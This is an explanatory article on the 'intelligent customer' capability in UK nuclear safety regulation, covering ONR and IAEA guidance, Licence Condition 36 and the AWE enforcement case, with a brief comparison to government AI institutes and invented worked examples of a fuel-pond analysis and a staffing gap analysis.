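# Regulator technical competence and the intelligent-customer capability: from nuclear safety to government AI institutes

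## What an intelligent customer is, and where the idea came from

An intelligent customer is an organisation that can decide what work it needs, specify and supervise that work, and judge whether to accept the result. The term comes from nuclear safety. British inspectors took it up in the 1990s, as power-station operators contracted out more of their technical work, to describe the expertise that an operator must keep for itself. Governments that set up bodies to examine advanced AI have since faced a related difficulty, because the companies that build the systems know more about them than the officials who test them, and can pay far more for people who understand them.

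The usual example is a company that runs a nuclear reactor and needs to show that the reactor can operate safely for some years more. It has too few specialists to do the analysis, so it pays an engineering firm to write the argument. When the firm concludes that the reactor is safe, the company has to decide whether to believe it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, discusses this situation in its guidance to inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024). Under the guidance, the company must be able to confirm that the firm is suitably qualified, followed an appropriate method and used the right data and assumptions. Its staff must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, but they need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis.

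The company that runs the reactor is the licensee. It holds the nuclear site licence and is legally responsible for safety there. The engineering firm is the licensee's contractor. The regulator grants the licence, attaches conditions to it, and can withhold permission when the argument for safety is inadequate. A licensee may contract out much of its work, but it remains legally responsible for safety.

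This document, called a safety case, sets out the argument and evidence that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. It may cover a whole power station or one modified piece of equipment. Under ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), inspectors examine its claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence, for normal running and for faults, hazards and human error. The safety case remains in use after the regulator has accepted it, because British licences require it to identify the limits within which staff may run the plant, according to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025). An error in the analysis can therefore carry over into daily operation.

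The contractor will nearly always know more about the safety case than anyone who reads it. Its analysts chose the method, the data and approximations that seemed harmless, and they may not have written all of this down. In a 1999 audit of British Energy, Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the forerunner of ONR, wrote that the licensee's experts need to understand what is in the safety case and also "what is not there and to know what should be there". (The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, later filed the audit with the US regulator.) Finding omissions is much harder than understanding what is written, because nothing in the document points to them.

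The regulator is even further removed from the work than the licensee, because it reads an argument that a contractor wrote and the licensee adopted. ONR samples safety cases rather than reading everything, and how deeply it samples depends partly on its confidence in how the licensee produces them. A licensee that cannot judge its contractor's work therefore weakens both its own check and the regulator's.

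### Two definitions

ONR's definition of an intelligent customer, which appears in its assessment principles and again in the 2024 guide, names five abilities. Applied to the purchased safety case, they come to roughly this:

1. The licensee sees where and when it needs work done. Someone on its staff notices, for instance, that the existing analysis of a component stops at an age which the component will soon pass.
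2. It specifies the work, so that the contractor analyses the right component under the right conditions.
3. It understands and sets suitable standards, such as how much test data a claim about the strength of a metal requires.
4. It supervises and controls the work while the contractor is doing it.
5. It reviews and evaluates the result, and accepts it.

Refusal is only implicit in the fifth ability, but ONR makes it explicit for the design authority, the part of the licensee's organisation that looks after the integrity of the plant's design over its whole life. ONR expects the design authority to know enough to understand outside designers' results, and to have formal authority to reject a design change.

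The 2024 guide also defines an intelligent customer more briefly, as an organisation or individual able to specify what a purchase must cover and how good it must be, and to check afterwards whether the delivery meets that specification. ONR credits this definition to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets international nuclear safety standards, but cites a 2011 OECD report for it.

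The shorter definition leaves out seeing the need for work and supervising it. A licensee could satisfy this definition by ordering an earthquake analysis and checking that it received what it ordered, without ever noticing that the plant's real weakness was flooding. It could also miss errors that leave little trace in a finished report, such as an analyst's use of material data from another, similar reactor. And because the buyer checks the work against its own specification, the check would not reveal a poor specification. The IAEA's 2016 safety requirements, which ONR quotes in an appendix under the heading "informed customer", partly fix this by requiring the buyer to understand clearly what it is buying and to judge it against the applicable safety requirements. The Western European regulators' association has a version close to ONR's list without its first item, in which licensees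 keep enough competent staff in house to specify, set standards for, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work.

The longer definition seems the better guide to what can go wrong. It also places the capability in the organisation, whereas the shorter one allows for it to sit with one person. ONR treats the capability as a function of the whole licensee, usually spread over several trained people.

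In the British Energy audit, the inspectors explained that "intelligent customer", in the nuclear sense, concerns whether the licensee has enough competence to understand the safety features of its plant and to set, interpret and achieve safety standards. A company could negotiate excellent contracts and still lack that competence. ONR warns that the term is not equivalent to "intelligent client", which builders and property managers use for an organisation that procures and runs projects well.

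### From privatisation to Licence Condition 36

The legal basis for the idea is older than the term. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only the user of a site can hold its licence, and the inspectorate took "user" to mean the company in day-to-day control, whose own staff manage the plant. The Act also makes the licensee liable for injury or damage from a nuclear occurrence, up to set limits and regardless of fault, and the licensee cannot pass that liability to anyone else. The inspectorate reasoned from these provisions that a licensee must be able to show that it controls its site through its own people, and that it cannot control contracted work that none of its staff understand.

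For a long time British operators had little difficulty with this, because they were mostly state-owned bodies with secure finances and considerable technical resources. In 1996 the government privatised the more modern stations under a holding company, British Energy, with one licensee for the stations in England and another for those in Scotland. Both licensees then cut staff under planned programmes and relied more on contractors.

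The inspectorate was then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which saw the danger early. HSE's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (1998), which the UK submitted under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, describes how "contractorisation" moves knowledge and experience from the licensee to a third party. HSE nonetheless concluded in August 1998 that its powers under the existing licences were sufficient to regulate staff reductions.

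The audit of British Energy followed in the spring of 1999. Inspectors interviewed more than 250 people at the two licensees and their main contractors. Managers had planned the cuts on the assumption that there would be less work. At the English company the work had not shrunk as expected, so it hired contractors, some of them former employees who had just taken voluntary severance. Supervising the contractors added to the workload of the remaining specialists. The company had only one expert left in some technical subjects, and the inspectors found only one manager there with anything formally written down about the intelligent-customer role. The inspectors liked the Scottish company's register of qualified people, but it listed only contractors in some subjects and nobody in at least one. The inspectors judged that none of this threatened the immediate safety of the stations, but they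 concluded that the licensees had been cutting without knowing the minimum expertise they had to retain.

Privatisation does not fully explain all this. According to Nuclear Engineering International, chief inspector Laurence Williams told a parliamentary committee that publicly and privately owned nuclear companies had felt much the same pressure to outsource and cut staff. The idea of the intelligent customer also predates the audit. An appendix to the audit lists five documents that discuss the concept in some form. The oldest dates from May 1996, and another is a 1998 audit of Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland.

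Within a year, HSE changed its mind about its powers and attached a new condition, Licence Condition 36, to every nuclear site licence. It did so at the end of July 1999, according to HSE's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Obligations* (2001). Nuclear Engineering International dates the condition to August 1999, but HSE's date is safer to rely on because HSE issued the condition. The first four parts took effect only in April 2000, to give licensees time to prepare. HSE therefore attached the condition after the audit teams' visits but before it published their findings in January 2000.

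HSE gave reasons for it other than the audit, though it may look like a response to the audit. HSE had been regulating staff cuts through voluntary agreements and through licence conditions meant for quality assurance and changes to equipment. Licensees had begun to resist HSE's involvement where it might delay their commercial plans, and the changes they proposed were becoming faster and broader.

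As HSE described it in 2001, the condition dealt with organisational change. A licensee had to consider the safety implications before it reorganised, and HSE could require a safety case for the reorganisation and delay it until satisfied. The current text, printed in ONR's *LC 36* and now titled "Organisational capability", keeps those controls and opens with a broader duty to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources. It does not use the words "intelligent customer", but in its guidance ONR tells inspectors to expect a licensee that uses contractors to keep enough expertise in house to act as an intelligent customer.

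### Buyer, regulator and AI institute

All of these rules apply to buyers. According to HSE's *Intelligent customer capability*, the principle mainly concerns organisations that use contractors, and the capability they need should match the hazard and their size. The detailed British expectations on posts, policies and records describe what a licensee must do to buy safely.

A nuclear regulator buys little. It does not order the reactor or the safety case, or direct the contractor, so the licensee does most of the work of identifying the need, writing the specification and supervising. British regulators have had reason to leave that work with the licensee. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* describes the inspectorate looking for ways to work with new licensees without letting them become dependent on it. If a regulator does a licensee's thinking, it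 in effect becomes part of the operator, and no independent party is left to check the result.

The ability to set standards and to evaluate does carry over to the regulator, which can also forbid the activity altogether, a power no customer has. In a 1993 case, the operator of the Trawsfynydd nuclear station in Wales had argued that its steel reactor pressure vessels were still sound, although they had received more than twice the neutron irradiation of any other steel vessel in that family of reactors. The inspectors rejected the safety case. HSE recounted that they were concerned the operator had inferred the properties of the steel from relatively few test results. The operator judged the cost of producing enough new data prohibitive and closed the station. The inspectors had commissioned none of the analysis, but they knew enough about irradiated steel to see that the evidence was insufficient.

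The regulator's counterpart to the intelligent-customer duty is called core competence, the expertise a regulator must have in-house to make informed decisions, whatever advice it buys. The IAEA has separate rules on it. HSE listed competence among the six elements of a regulator's independence, alongside political, legislative and financial independence. Inspectors who cannot assess a claim have to take somebody's word for it, and the person best placed to explain the claim usually works for the licensee. When a regulator pays outside specialists for analysis or research, it becomes a customer too, and all five abilities apply to it.

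AI institutes fit neither role well. These are government bodies that test and study advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known as CAISI until 2026). An institute usually does not buy the models it tests, so it has no payment to withhold, and it did not specify the models or supervise their training. Most institutes also cannot license or forbid a model. Of the five abilities, evaluation applies to institutes almost unchanged. The first applies in a modified form, since staff must work out for themselves which dangers to look for. Institutes can set standards, but these have effect only as far as developers choose to follow them or another authority enforces them.

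AI institutes also largely lack two supports that nuclear regulators have. The first is that the burden of proof lies on the company: a British licensee has to satisfy the regulator with a safety case before it may proceed. An institute without legal powers generally has to produce much of its own evidence, with whatever access the developer grants. The second is the licensee, which is legally liable and is meant to be able to find faults in a contractor's work, as the regulator is. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, typically designs, trains and sells the model itself. Its own safety staff may challenge the work, much as a design authority does inside a nuclear company, but there is no informed buyer, so the institute may well be the first outsider with both the skill and the access to disagree.

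An institute does not need a licensee's knowledge of contracts, supply chains and plant records, and a small staff can choose a few questions and study them in depth. On those questions, though, it probably needs to be closer to a working practitioner than a nuclear customer does, because it often has to design and run the tests itself, whereas ONR's licensee can review an analysis that it could not have produced.

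The nuclear guidance applies with few changes to the parts of government that buy AI. A ministry that buys an AI system for its own safety-critical work has to know what it needs, specify it, oversee the work and be prepared to reject the product. An AI institute has the same responsibilities when it hires an outside firm to build a test, and it must then decide whether the test measures what the firm claims.

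## How a nuclear operator keeps and proves the capability

ONR's 2024 guide, NS-TAST-GD-049, sets out seven principles for a licensee that uses contractors, roughly in the order of a purchase. The licensee works out what expertise it must hold itself, writes a policy on what it will buy, names the people who will act as customer, chooses a contractor, supervises the work, and accepts or refuses the result. The guide is advice to inspectors and has no legal force of its own, but Licence Condition 36 gives much of it legal backing.

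An invented example illustrates each step. Suppose a licensee stores used reactor fuel under water in a pond. The fuel still gives off heat, so two pumps circulate the water through coolers. The licensee wants to remove one pump for several weeks of repairs. First, it needs a fault analysis to work out how long the water would take to boil if the other pump failed, and whether staff could restore cooling in time. The licensee rarely needs such an analysis and would like to buy it from an engineering firm.

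### What the licensee must hold itself

The licensee starts with its core safety capability, the knowledge, experience and people it must have in-house to stay in control of safety. ONR expects this to include technical, operational and managerial people who together understand the safety case, keep it up to date and run the plant according to it. An established licensee must justify the size of this group, though the guide gives no figure. For the pond, the licensee would need at least an engineer who knows why the safety case limits the water temperature, operators who know how the pumps behave, and a manager with the authority to postpone the repair.

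The design authority is part of the core safety capability. ONR wants it to have a reporting line to the board and, to avoid a conflict of interest, to be independent of the people who operate the plant. It can reject design changes and recommend that operators change what they are doing or stop. Its staff should know the reasons for the design, the experiments it rests on and the assumptions the designers made, so that they can say, for example, whether the pond was meant to run on one pump.

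The licensee must keep all this expertise within its organisation, but the people need not all be its employees. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement, but it also accepts staff seconded from a parent company and embedded contractors. Secondees must not be able to go back, singly or as a group, unless the licensee has arranged for continuity. Embedded contractors are outside workers who go through the licensee's induction and competence checks, follow its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee. They may also serve as intelligent customers.

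So one contractor's employee could judge another contractor's work. The guide sets no maximum share for such people, only an expectation that the licensee consider the balance and justify it. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) is somewhat stricter, because a licensee must show that it has enough employees of its own to sustain the intelligent-customer and design-authority functions, and nobody may hold conflicting roles. That would presumably stop an embedded contractor from judging work by their own firm, although the guidance does not cover the case.

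The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) sets out the industry's practical way of sorting outside help. People who fill a continuing safety role belong on the licensee's list of posts, whoever employs them. Those who come in for a particular task, such as maintaining a crane or writing safety cases during a busy period, stay off the list, and the licensee must be an intelligent customer for their work. The firm analysing the pond would be in this group. Emergency services and other bodies that the licensee does not control form a separate category.

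In its guide, ONR tells licensees always to treat a "responsible designer" as an external resource. ONR uses this term for an organisation with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of parts of the plant, often the company that designed them. The rule applies even before construction of a new station, when ONR acknowledges that such a company may well know the plant much better than the licensee does.

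The guide gives no reasons for this rule, but ONR's guidance on design authorities suggests them. The licensee has to judge the designer's results. The designer is bound to the licensee only by contract, and the plant may outlast the designer. ONR therefore expects the licensee to plan for the designer's insolvency or takeover, and to protect its access to the designer's knowledge. During a construction project, the licensee should gradually build up design knowledge in its own organisation, or transfer it there, so that it depends less on the designer by the time the reactor operates. The designer should not bypass the design authority by dealing directly with the plant's operators.

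### Deciding what to buy, and who will be the customer

The next element is a "make or buy" policy, which explains what work the licensee does itself and what it contracts out. The board should own this policy, because ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and expects its members to be trained in that role. Cost may influence a decision to contract work out, but it must not override safety in the short or long term. If a licensee wants contractors to manage an activity as well as carry it out, ONR inspectors may ask whether the licensee would still control it.

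Buying the pond analysis is easy to defend because the work comes up every few years and needs specialised software, which the licensee's engineers would use too rarely to stay good at. Contracting out the upkeep of the pond's safety case as well would be harder to defend, since the licensee might eventually have nobody who knows how the pond behaves.

The licensee then has to identify its intelligent customers in its nuclear baseline, the documented list of posts and competences it needs to run the site safely. ONR wants the baseline to cover every post that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, immediately or years later. This includes maintenance workers and people who write safety cases, as well as managers. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum notes the argument that every part of an organisation supports safety, even the canteen that feeds the operators, but warns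 that such a long list would draw attention away from the posts that matter most.

The baseline should describe a fully capable organisation, not just the smallest crew that could shut the plant down safely. Staff numbers have to allow for leave, training and sickness, and an absence of more than four weeks needs a formal risk assessment. One person may hold several roles if they have time for all of them. ONR says explicitly that naming someone for every role is not enough, because the people named must realistically be able to do the work.

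In the example, the baseline would include a post for someone competent to judge analyses of pond cooling. If that person left halfway through the contract, ONR would expect a formal handover. Otherwise the successor might not know which assumptions their predecessor had agreed to.

### Finding the weak points

Even an organisation that has filled every post on its baseline can lose an essential skill if one person resigns. Licensees therefore carry out a vulnerability assessment to identify people and services that they could lose and would struggle to replace.

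According to ONR, a licensee that uses contractors is more vulnerable when the service is scarce and in demand, the task requires a lot of site-specific knowledge, or qualified replacements are hard to find. If a licensee depends on one person or one specialised firm for essential safety work, it has to justify this and explain what it would do if the contract ended. For example, it might have enough of its own staff to keep the plant safe until another firm could take over. Within its own organisation, the licensee looks for posts that only one person can fill, people with too many roles, posts held by contractors, and approaching retirements.

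A count of vacancies would miss much of this, as a worked example in the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's guide shows. All eight kinds of post in the example are fully staffed, but three need immediate action. The safety manager and the senior engineers are about to retire and nobody has planned for it, and another engineer is the only person with a particular skill and has no successor. A technician who is not yet fully competent causes less concern, because a training plan is under way.

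Most remedies are slow. A licensee can train successors, or employ more people with a scarce skill than its present workload requires. Some companies have worked together to train specialists in criticality, the discipline of preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. Others record structured interviews with experienced staff before they leave, though the notice period may be too short. To depend less on a contractor, the licensee can find a second supplier or prepare to bring the work in-house.

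Vulnerabilities can also make each other worse. Suppose the same firm has done every analysis of the pond for fifteen years, and the licensee's only pond specialist retires. The licensee would then have nobody who could spot a mistake in the firm's work, and no other firm would know the pond well enough to check it.

### Choosing and supervising the contractor

When it invites bids, the licensee should state the competence, standards and resources it expects. ONR wants evidence that the contractor's people are as well qualified as the licensee's own staff would have to be for the same role. The same applies to subcontractors and to off-site work anywhere in the world. After awarding the contract, the licensee should give the contractor only work it has found the contractor competent to do. For the pond, it would need to know who will do the calculations, whether they have analysed ponds before,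 and whether the firm plans to subcontract any of the work. ONR asks licensees to avoid needlessly long supply chains, since each company has to pass the requirements on accurately to the next.

Contractors' staff must also understand why their work matters for nuclear safety. An analyst who knows that operators will rely on the boiling time in an emergency is probably more likely to mention an awkward uncertainty than one who was only given a list of inputs.

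How closely the licensee supervises a contractor depends on the hazard and the contractor's record, and it may supervise less if it has good reason to trust the contractor's own quality checks. For an analysis, the licensee can usually intervene most usefully before anyone runs the computer model. If it has agreed the method and main inputs by then, it can reject a bad assumption without throwing away months of work.

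### What the licensee must be able to ask

The firm now reports that the pond water would take 61 hours to boil after the second pump failed. Operators can connect a spare pump in 36 hours, so the repair looks safe.

The licensee's engineer can check that figure without the firm's software. If the water is well mixed and loses no heat, the time it takes to boil is

time = (mass of water × specific heat × temperature rise) ÷ heating power

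The pond holds 1,500 tonnes of water at 30°C. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules, so heating the pond to 100°C takes about 440 billion joules. The engineer expects the fuel to give off 5 megawatts during the repair, or 5 million joules a second. At that rate the water boils after about 24.5 hours, well before the spare pump is ready. The pond also loses some heat through evaporation and through its walls, which would lengthen the time, but this is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

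A heating power of 2 megawatts, however, gives almost exactly 61 hours. The engineer asks and learns that the firm used the heat from the fuel now in the pond, but the licensee plans to unload much hotter fuel from the reactor just before the repair starts. The firm did the arithmetic correctly but for the wrong fuel. If nobody had told the firm about the plan, the fault may lie in the licensee's own specification.

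The licensee should be as able to question the method as the data. For example, it could ask whether anyone has compared the software's predictions with measurements from a similar pond, and whether the model treats the water as evenly mixed or can show hot water collecting above the hottest fuel.

The assumptions need the same treatment. The firm may have assumed that the pond is full when the pump fails, that somebody notices the alarm at once and that the spare pump has electricity. A power cut could disable both pumps. The report may also omit a fault. The repair involves opening pipework, and if a valve leaks, the pond could lose water as well as cooling. Someone who knows the plant is more likely to think of this than someone who knows only the software.

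Under ONR's guide, the licensee can leave the rest to the contractor, including building and running the detailed model of the water's flow and working out the statistical uncertainty. ONR's guidance on design authorities lists the ability to reproduce design calculations "if needed" among the minimum requirements, but according to a footnote, the licensee will normally meet this requirement through a close contract with a responsible designer. ONR therefore seems to want the licensee to have dependable access to people who can repeat the calculation, even if it does not employ them.

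The last step is formal acceptance. The intelligent customer confirms that the work is complete and meets the technical specification, and may bring in other experts to help. In this case, it should reject the work. The firm then has to repeat the analysis with the right heat load, and the licensee has to delay the repair, delay unloading the fuel, or find a faster way to connect the spare pump. Physical components go through a similar check. If a manufacturer departs from the specification, the design authority decides whether to accept the part as it is or have it reworked, and it can overrule a main contractor that has wrongly accepted a departure.

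### How an inspector tests the claim

Inspectors take a selection of contracted work and ask the licensee how it knew it needed outside help, where the specification came from, how it judged the technical quality of the bids, and how it decided that the result was good enough. They also consider whether the licensee can lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator. This may be the hardest part to fake, because a contractor can write the licensee's slides but cannot easily prepare it for every follow-up question. At a meeting about the pond, the contractor's analyst could reasonably answer a question about the computer model. But if the licensee also needed the analyst to explain why the heat load matters, the inspector would have reason to doubt that the licensee understands its own safety case.

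ONR's *Sizewell C site inspection ID IR 53471* (2025) describes a real test of this kind. Framatome, a French manufacturer, is making the two reactor pressure vessels and eight steam generators for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station planned for the east coast of England. The company building Hinkley Point C, another new British station, had said that promised quality improvements at Framatome had not shown up in the components for its second reactor. ONR therefore expected Sizewell C, as intelligent customer, to show that it understood the problems and was watching the manufacturing closely enough to find hidden errors that could weaken the components. ONR gave a green rating, meaning it saw no need for formal action.

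Other inspections cover the whole organisation. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53844* (2026), inspectors read the strategies and policies of the licensee's quality department and then talked to its staff. They wanted to know whether the department had enough technical capability for the near and medium term and could grow with the project.

Inspectors checking compliance with Licence Condition 36 question the board, the person responsible for the arrangements, managers and the workforce so they can compare their accounts. ONR's inspection guide lists indirect signs of trouble to watch for, such as safety improvements without the resources to carry them out, persistent staff shortages, unqualified people who stay in post for long periods, and late maintenance. It also warns of "salami slicing", in which a licensee carries out a large reorganisation as a series of small changes, none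 of which looks important enough to examine closely.

### Where the scheme breaks down

Outsourcing can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In its guide, ONR acknowledges that established licensees may have come to use more contractors "without a coherent policy", and asks them to show afterwards that this does not harm safety. This puts the regulator in a weak position, because by then the licensee may have lost the people who could have judged whether the work was safe to contract out, and it will probably find it easier to justify the contract than to rebuild the skill. The rules on organisational change should catch this earlier, but only if somebody recognises a series of ordinary contracts as a change to the organisation.

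Retirements are easier to predict, but a licensee can identify one years ahead, list it as a vulnerability and still do nothing. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum advises licensees to watch for vulnerabilities that stay on the list from one review to the next, because these may mean that the baseline is wrong or that the department has a deeper problem.

Supervision of contractors also falls short in practice. New Power's *Nuclear regulator puts Hinkley Point C supply chain assurance on amber warning* (2018) reported that ONR had found "deficiencies" in how the station's builder managed its supply chain and assured quality. Three years later, ONR's *QU08 adequacy of arrangements for the management of manufacturing oversight* (2021) recorded notable improvements at the same company but gave another amber rating, because records for some contracts were still incomplete, inaccurate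 or of poor quality. ONR's *Springfields Works* (2025) gave a nuclear fuel site an amber rating after an inspection that focused on the control of contractors and on intrusive work on hazardous systems. These ratings suggest that even companies under close regulatory attention find it hard to oversee contractors consistently, though none of them means that a contractor's faulty work went into service.

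The most detailed public record concerns the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The dispute was about AWE's baseline and how it assessed reorganisations, not about a particular contractor, but a licensee's intelligent-customer posts should also appear in the baseline. ONR had already tried an enforcement letter, targeted inspections and advice, according to *Improvements required at AWE* (2019). It then served improvement notices on AWE's two sites with a deadline of January 2021, although it saw no immediate risk to nuclear safety. *AWE improvement notices extended* (2021) reports that ONR moved the deadline to December 2021 because of the pandemic and a Ministry of Defence decision to change how AWE operated.

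In October 2021 the baseline was still unfinished, and maintenance of some of it had lapsed. ONR's *LC36 Compliance Inspection* (2021) found that AWE could not fully assess its vulnerabilities because it did not yet have a complete list of posts. Its assessments of organisational change might also leave out people whose work affected safety. AWE's internal reviewers had rightly been challenging the organisation, but it had no credible plans to back up its responses. ONR gave an amber rating and decided that a second extension would be disproportionate, given the progress AWE had made.

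At the next inspection, in January 2022, the inspector found that the plan had improved and that AWE had handled the four sampled organisational changes soundly. But ONR's *Compliance with meeting the requirements of LC36 Improvement Notices* (2022) reports that AWE could not adequately show how it managed vulnerabilities in its maintenance department. ONR rated the inspection amber again and sent a letter of advice.

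A year later ONR rated AWE green and proposed to close the outstanding issues. By then AWE had revised its baseline, improved its governance and started reporting on vulnerabilities. But according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2023), the maintenance department still could not show that its part of the baseline included all the relevant staff, or how it was dealing with the weaknesses it had found. The inspector could not sample that part of the baseline and raised a new issue about it.

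AWE had improved, and a green rating allows for some unresolved issues. But three and a half years after the formal notices, it had the procedures, performance measures and governance in place, while one department where people work on the plant could not show that it had the staff it needed. A licensee can therefore spend years improving its system for managing expertise before an inspector can confirm that the expertise is there. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that arrangements added afterwards to satisfy a licence condition encourage a culture concerned with the appearance of compliance, though the public record does not establish that this happened at AWE.

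## How a nuclear regulator builds its own expertise

Nuclear regulators question licensees about their staffing, but they also have staffing duties of their own. The IAEA sets these out in three documents, each more practical than the last. *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1, 2016) contains the requirements. *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12, 2018) quotes the main staffing requirements and recommends ways to meet them. *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* (Safety Reports Series No. 79, 2013) provides a method for identifying the skills a regulator lacks. Countries can mostly choose whether to adopt these standards, but they must follow them in operations that the IAEA assists.

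### What the IAEA asks of a regulator

Under GSR Part 1, a regulator must employ enough qualified staff for the number and kind of facilities it oversees. It needs a plan that states how many people it requires, what they must know, and how it will make up for qualified staff leaving. It must also base its training on an analysis of the skills it needs. The IAEA gives no headcount in GSG-12 because the right size depends on the facilities, the country's laws and how the regulator works.

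A regulator may also buy advice. Requirement 20 of GSR Part 1 obliges it to obtain expert help where necessary, but "this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". If a regulator approves a reactor on a consultant's mistaken advice, the regulator is still responsible for the decision.

A nuclear regulator can only carry its responsibility if it has enough core competence to tell good advice from bad. According to the IAEA's GSG-12, this applies to anything it receives from advisory committees, outside experts and licensees. Its staff should be able to run the regulatory system when no outside expert is immediately available, and it should not delegate responsibility for core functions such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. Like HSE, the IAEA treats competence as a condition of the regulator's independence.

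Until 2018 a separate guide, GSG-4, covered the use of outside experts. GSG-12 replaced it and moved the subject to an appendix, which describes the regulator as an intelligent customer in much the same sense as a licensee. The appendix accepts many reasons for using outside experts, such as a sudden rise in workload, the need for a second opinion, or the need to build up skills the regulator lacks. It also allows a regulator to outsource some activities permanently if they are complex, specialised or rare. Permanent outsourcing is awkward because the regulator has most reason to outsource the subjects its own staff find hardest, and those are also the subjects in which they are least able to judge the work they receive.

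The IAEA wants the regulator to remain visibly in charge of the experts it hires. An expert should not say anything to a licensee that might sound like an official demand, so someone from the regulator should supervise meetings between them. The regulator's own staff must not steer the expert towards a convenient answer, and should record the advice and how they dealt with differing professional views. A firm that also works for licensees should keep the staff who do that work separate from those who advise the regulator. If the regulator cannot confirm that a firm has adequate safeguards against conflicts of interest, it should seek another opinion.

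GSG-12 is fairly optimistic about recruitment. It says established regulators can generally hire people with the right degrees and years of relevant experience, but rarely people who already know how to regulate, unless they come from another regulator. New staff should therefore start with limited tasks under supervision. The IAEA's 2013 report is gloomier, citing retirements, fewer university courses in nuclear subjects and competition from other employers. Both documents accept that nearly everyone who joins a regulator will need training, even good engineers. GSG-12 also acknowledges that managers often face pressure to cut or postpone training when something more urgent comes up.

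### Four groups of competences

In Safety Reports Series 79, competence means the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a person needs for a particular job. The IAEA sorts the competences of a regulator into four groups, which it calls quadrants. For someone who oversees the pond of used fuel in the earlier example, they might look like this:

1. The legal and organisational basis: the inspector knows the nuclear safety laws, the regulator's policies, and what powers it has to stop a repair.
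2. Technical disciplines: an assessor understands how heat moves through water, and a colleague understands how the pond's walls would behave in an earthquake.
3. Regulatory practice: staff know how to assess a safety case, grant or refuse permission, inspect a site, enforce the rules and write new ones.
4. Personal and behavioural competences: they can analyse a problem, explain their findings to the licensee and keep their judgement under stress.

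Engineers hired from industry usually have strong technical skills, but the IAEA expects new recruits to be weakest in the law and in regulatory practice.

The report includes sample tables that link these groups to a regulator's tasks. To assess a safety case, staff need technical knowledge at every depth, from basic science to specialised fields. To grant, suspend or withdraw a licence, they need to know the law, the licensing process and how to assess a case. The tables list no technical disciplines for this task, though a footnote adds a baseline of technical skill. The official who signs the licence may therefore be relying on a colleague who understood the evidence. This seems reasonable as long as there is such a colleague, but a regulator that has contracted out the assessment may have nobody who can explain why the licence is safe to grant.

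### A gap analysis in one small unit

The four groups describe what a regulator might need. To find out what it lacks, managers carry out a gap analysis. They break each of the regulator's functions into tasks and decide which competences each task requires and at what level. The IAEA suggests three levels. Basic is general competence in the subject, medium is enough for routine cases, and high is for more complex cases or strategic work. Staff then rate themselves, and managers make their own assessment using performance reviews. Together, the two sets of ratings indicate which competences the organisation has. Managers compare these with what it needs, rank the gaps by their importance to the regulator's functions, and choose how to fill them.

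Suppose a regulator has a small unit responsible for used-fuel ponds at five sites (the unit and its numbers are invented). The head of the unit starts with the workload. Licensees submit about 12 safety cases a year that involve cooling, and each takes an assessor 25 working days, or 300 days in total. After leave, training, emergency exercises and other duties, an assessor has about 150 days a year for this work, so the unit needs two cooling assessors. The same calculation for its other tasks brings the total to ten posts.

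| Work | Posts needed | Posts filled | People at the required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cooling | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Assessing structures and earthquakes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing criticality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing human and organisational factors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspecting sites | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Leading the unit and recommending permissions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Eight of the unit's ten posts are filled, but only six have someone who can do the whole job. One cooling assessor has reached the medium level and can handle routine cases, but would struggle with a disputed computer model. One inspector, who arrived from a licensee six months ago, knows ponds better than anyone else in the unit but does not yet know how to gather evidence for enforcement.

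The gaps need different remedies. The inspector mainly needs training and supervised visits, and should not inspect their former employer's site yet. The IAEA recommends waiting until such recruits no longer identify with that company. The less experienced cooling assessor can learn from the more experienced one, who takes the difficult cases in the meantime. For structures, the unit can advertise the vacancy and buy some analysis from a consultant, because its remaining specialist can write the specification and judge the result.

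The unit has no specialist in human and organisational factors, which covers matters such as whether operators would notice an alarm and connect the spare pump in time. If it hired a consultant, nobody in the unit could properly check the work. GSG-12 also advises regulators to employ their own specialists in this subject. The head would therefore probably fill this vacancy first, and borrow someone from another unit until a recruit arrives.

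A regulator's first specialist in a subject generally seems to be much more useful than its second, because one competent person can supervise outside help and so give the regulator access to far more expertise than that person has. But the regulator then depends on one person, which is a weakness licensees look for in their vulnerability assessments. The table shows no gap in criticality, for example, but the unit has only one specialist in it. GSG-12 therefore asks for succession planning, and the 2013 report recommends considering future needs as well as present ones.

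The method's weak point is its ratings. The IAEA supplies a software tool, SARCoN, with detailed questions, but it relies heavily on what staff and their managers think of the staff's abilities. Staff who have never dealt with a sophisticated case may not know how far they are from being able to, and a manager who is not a specialist may not know either. The three levels are also broad, and the definition of the medium level leaves the regulator to decide what counts as routine. A gap analysis is therefore better at finding subjects in which the regulator has nobody than at telling a good specialist from a mediocre one.

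### Specialists inside the regulator or beside it

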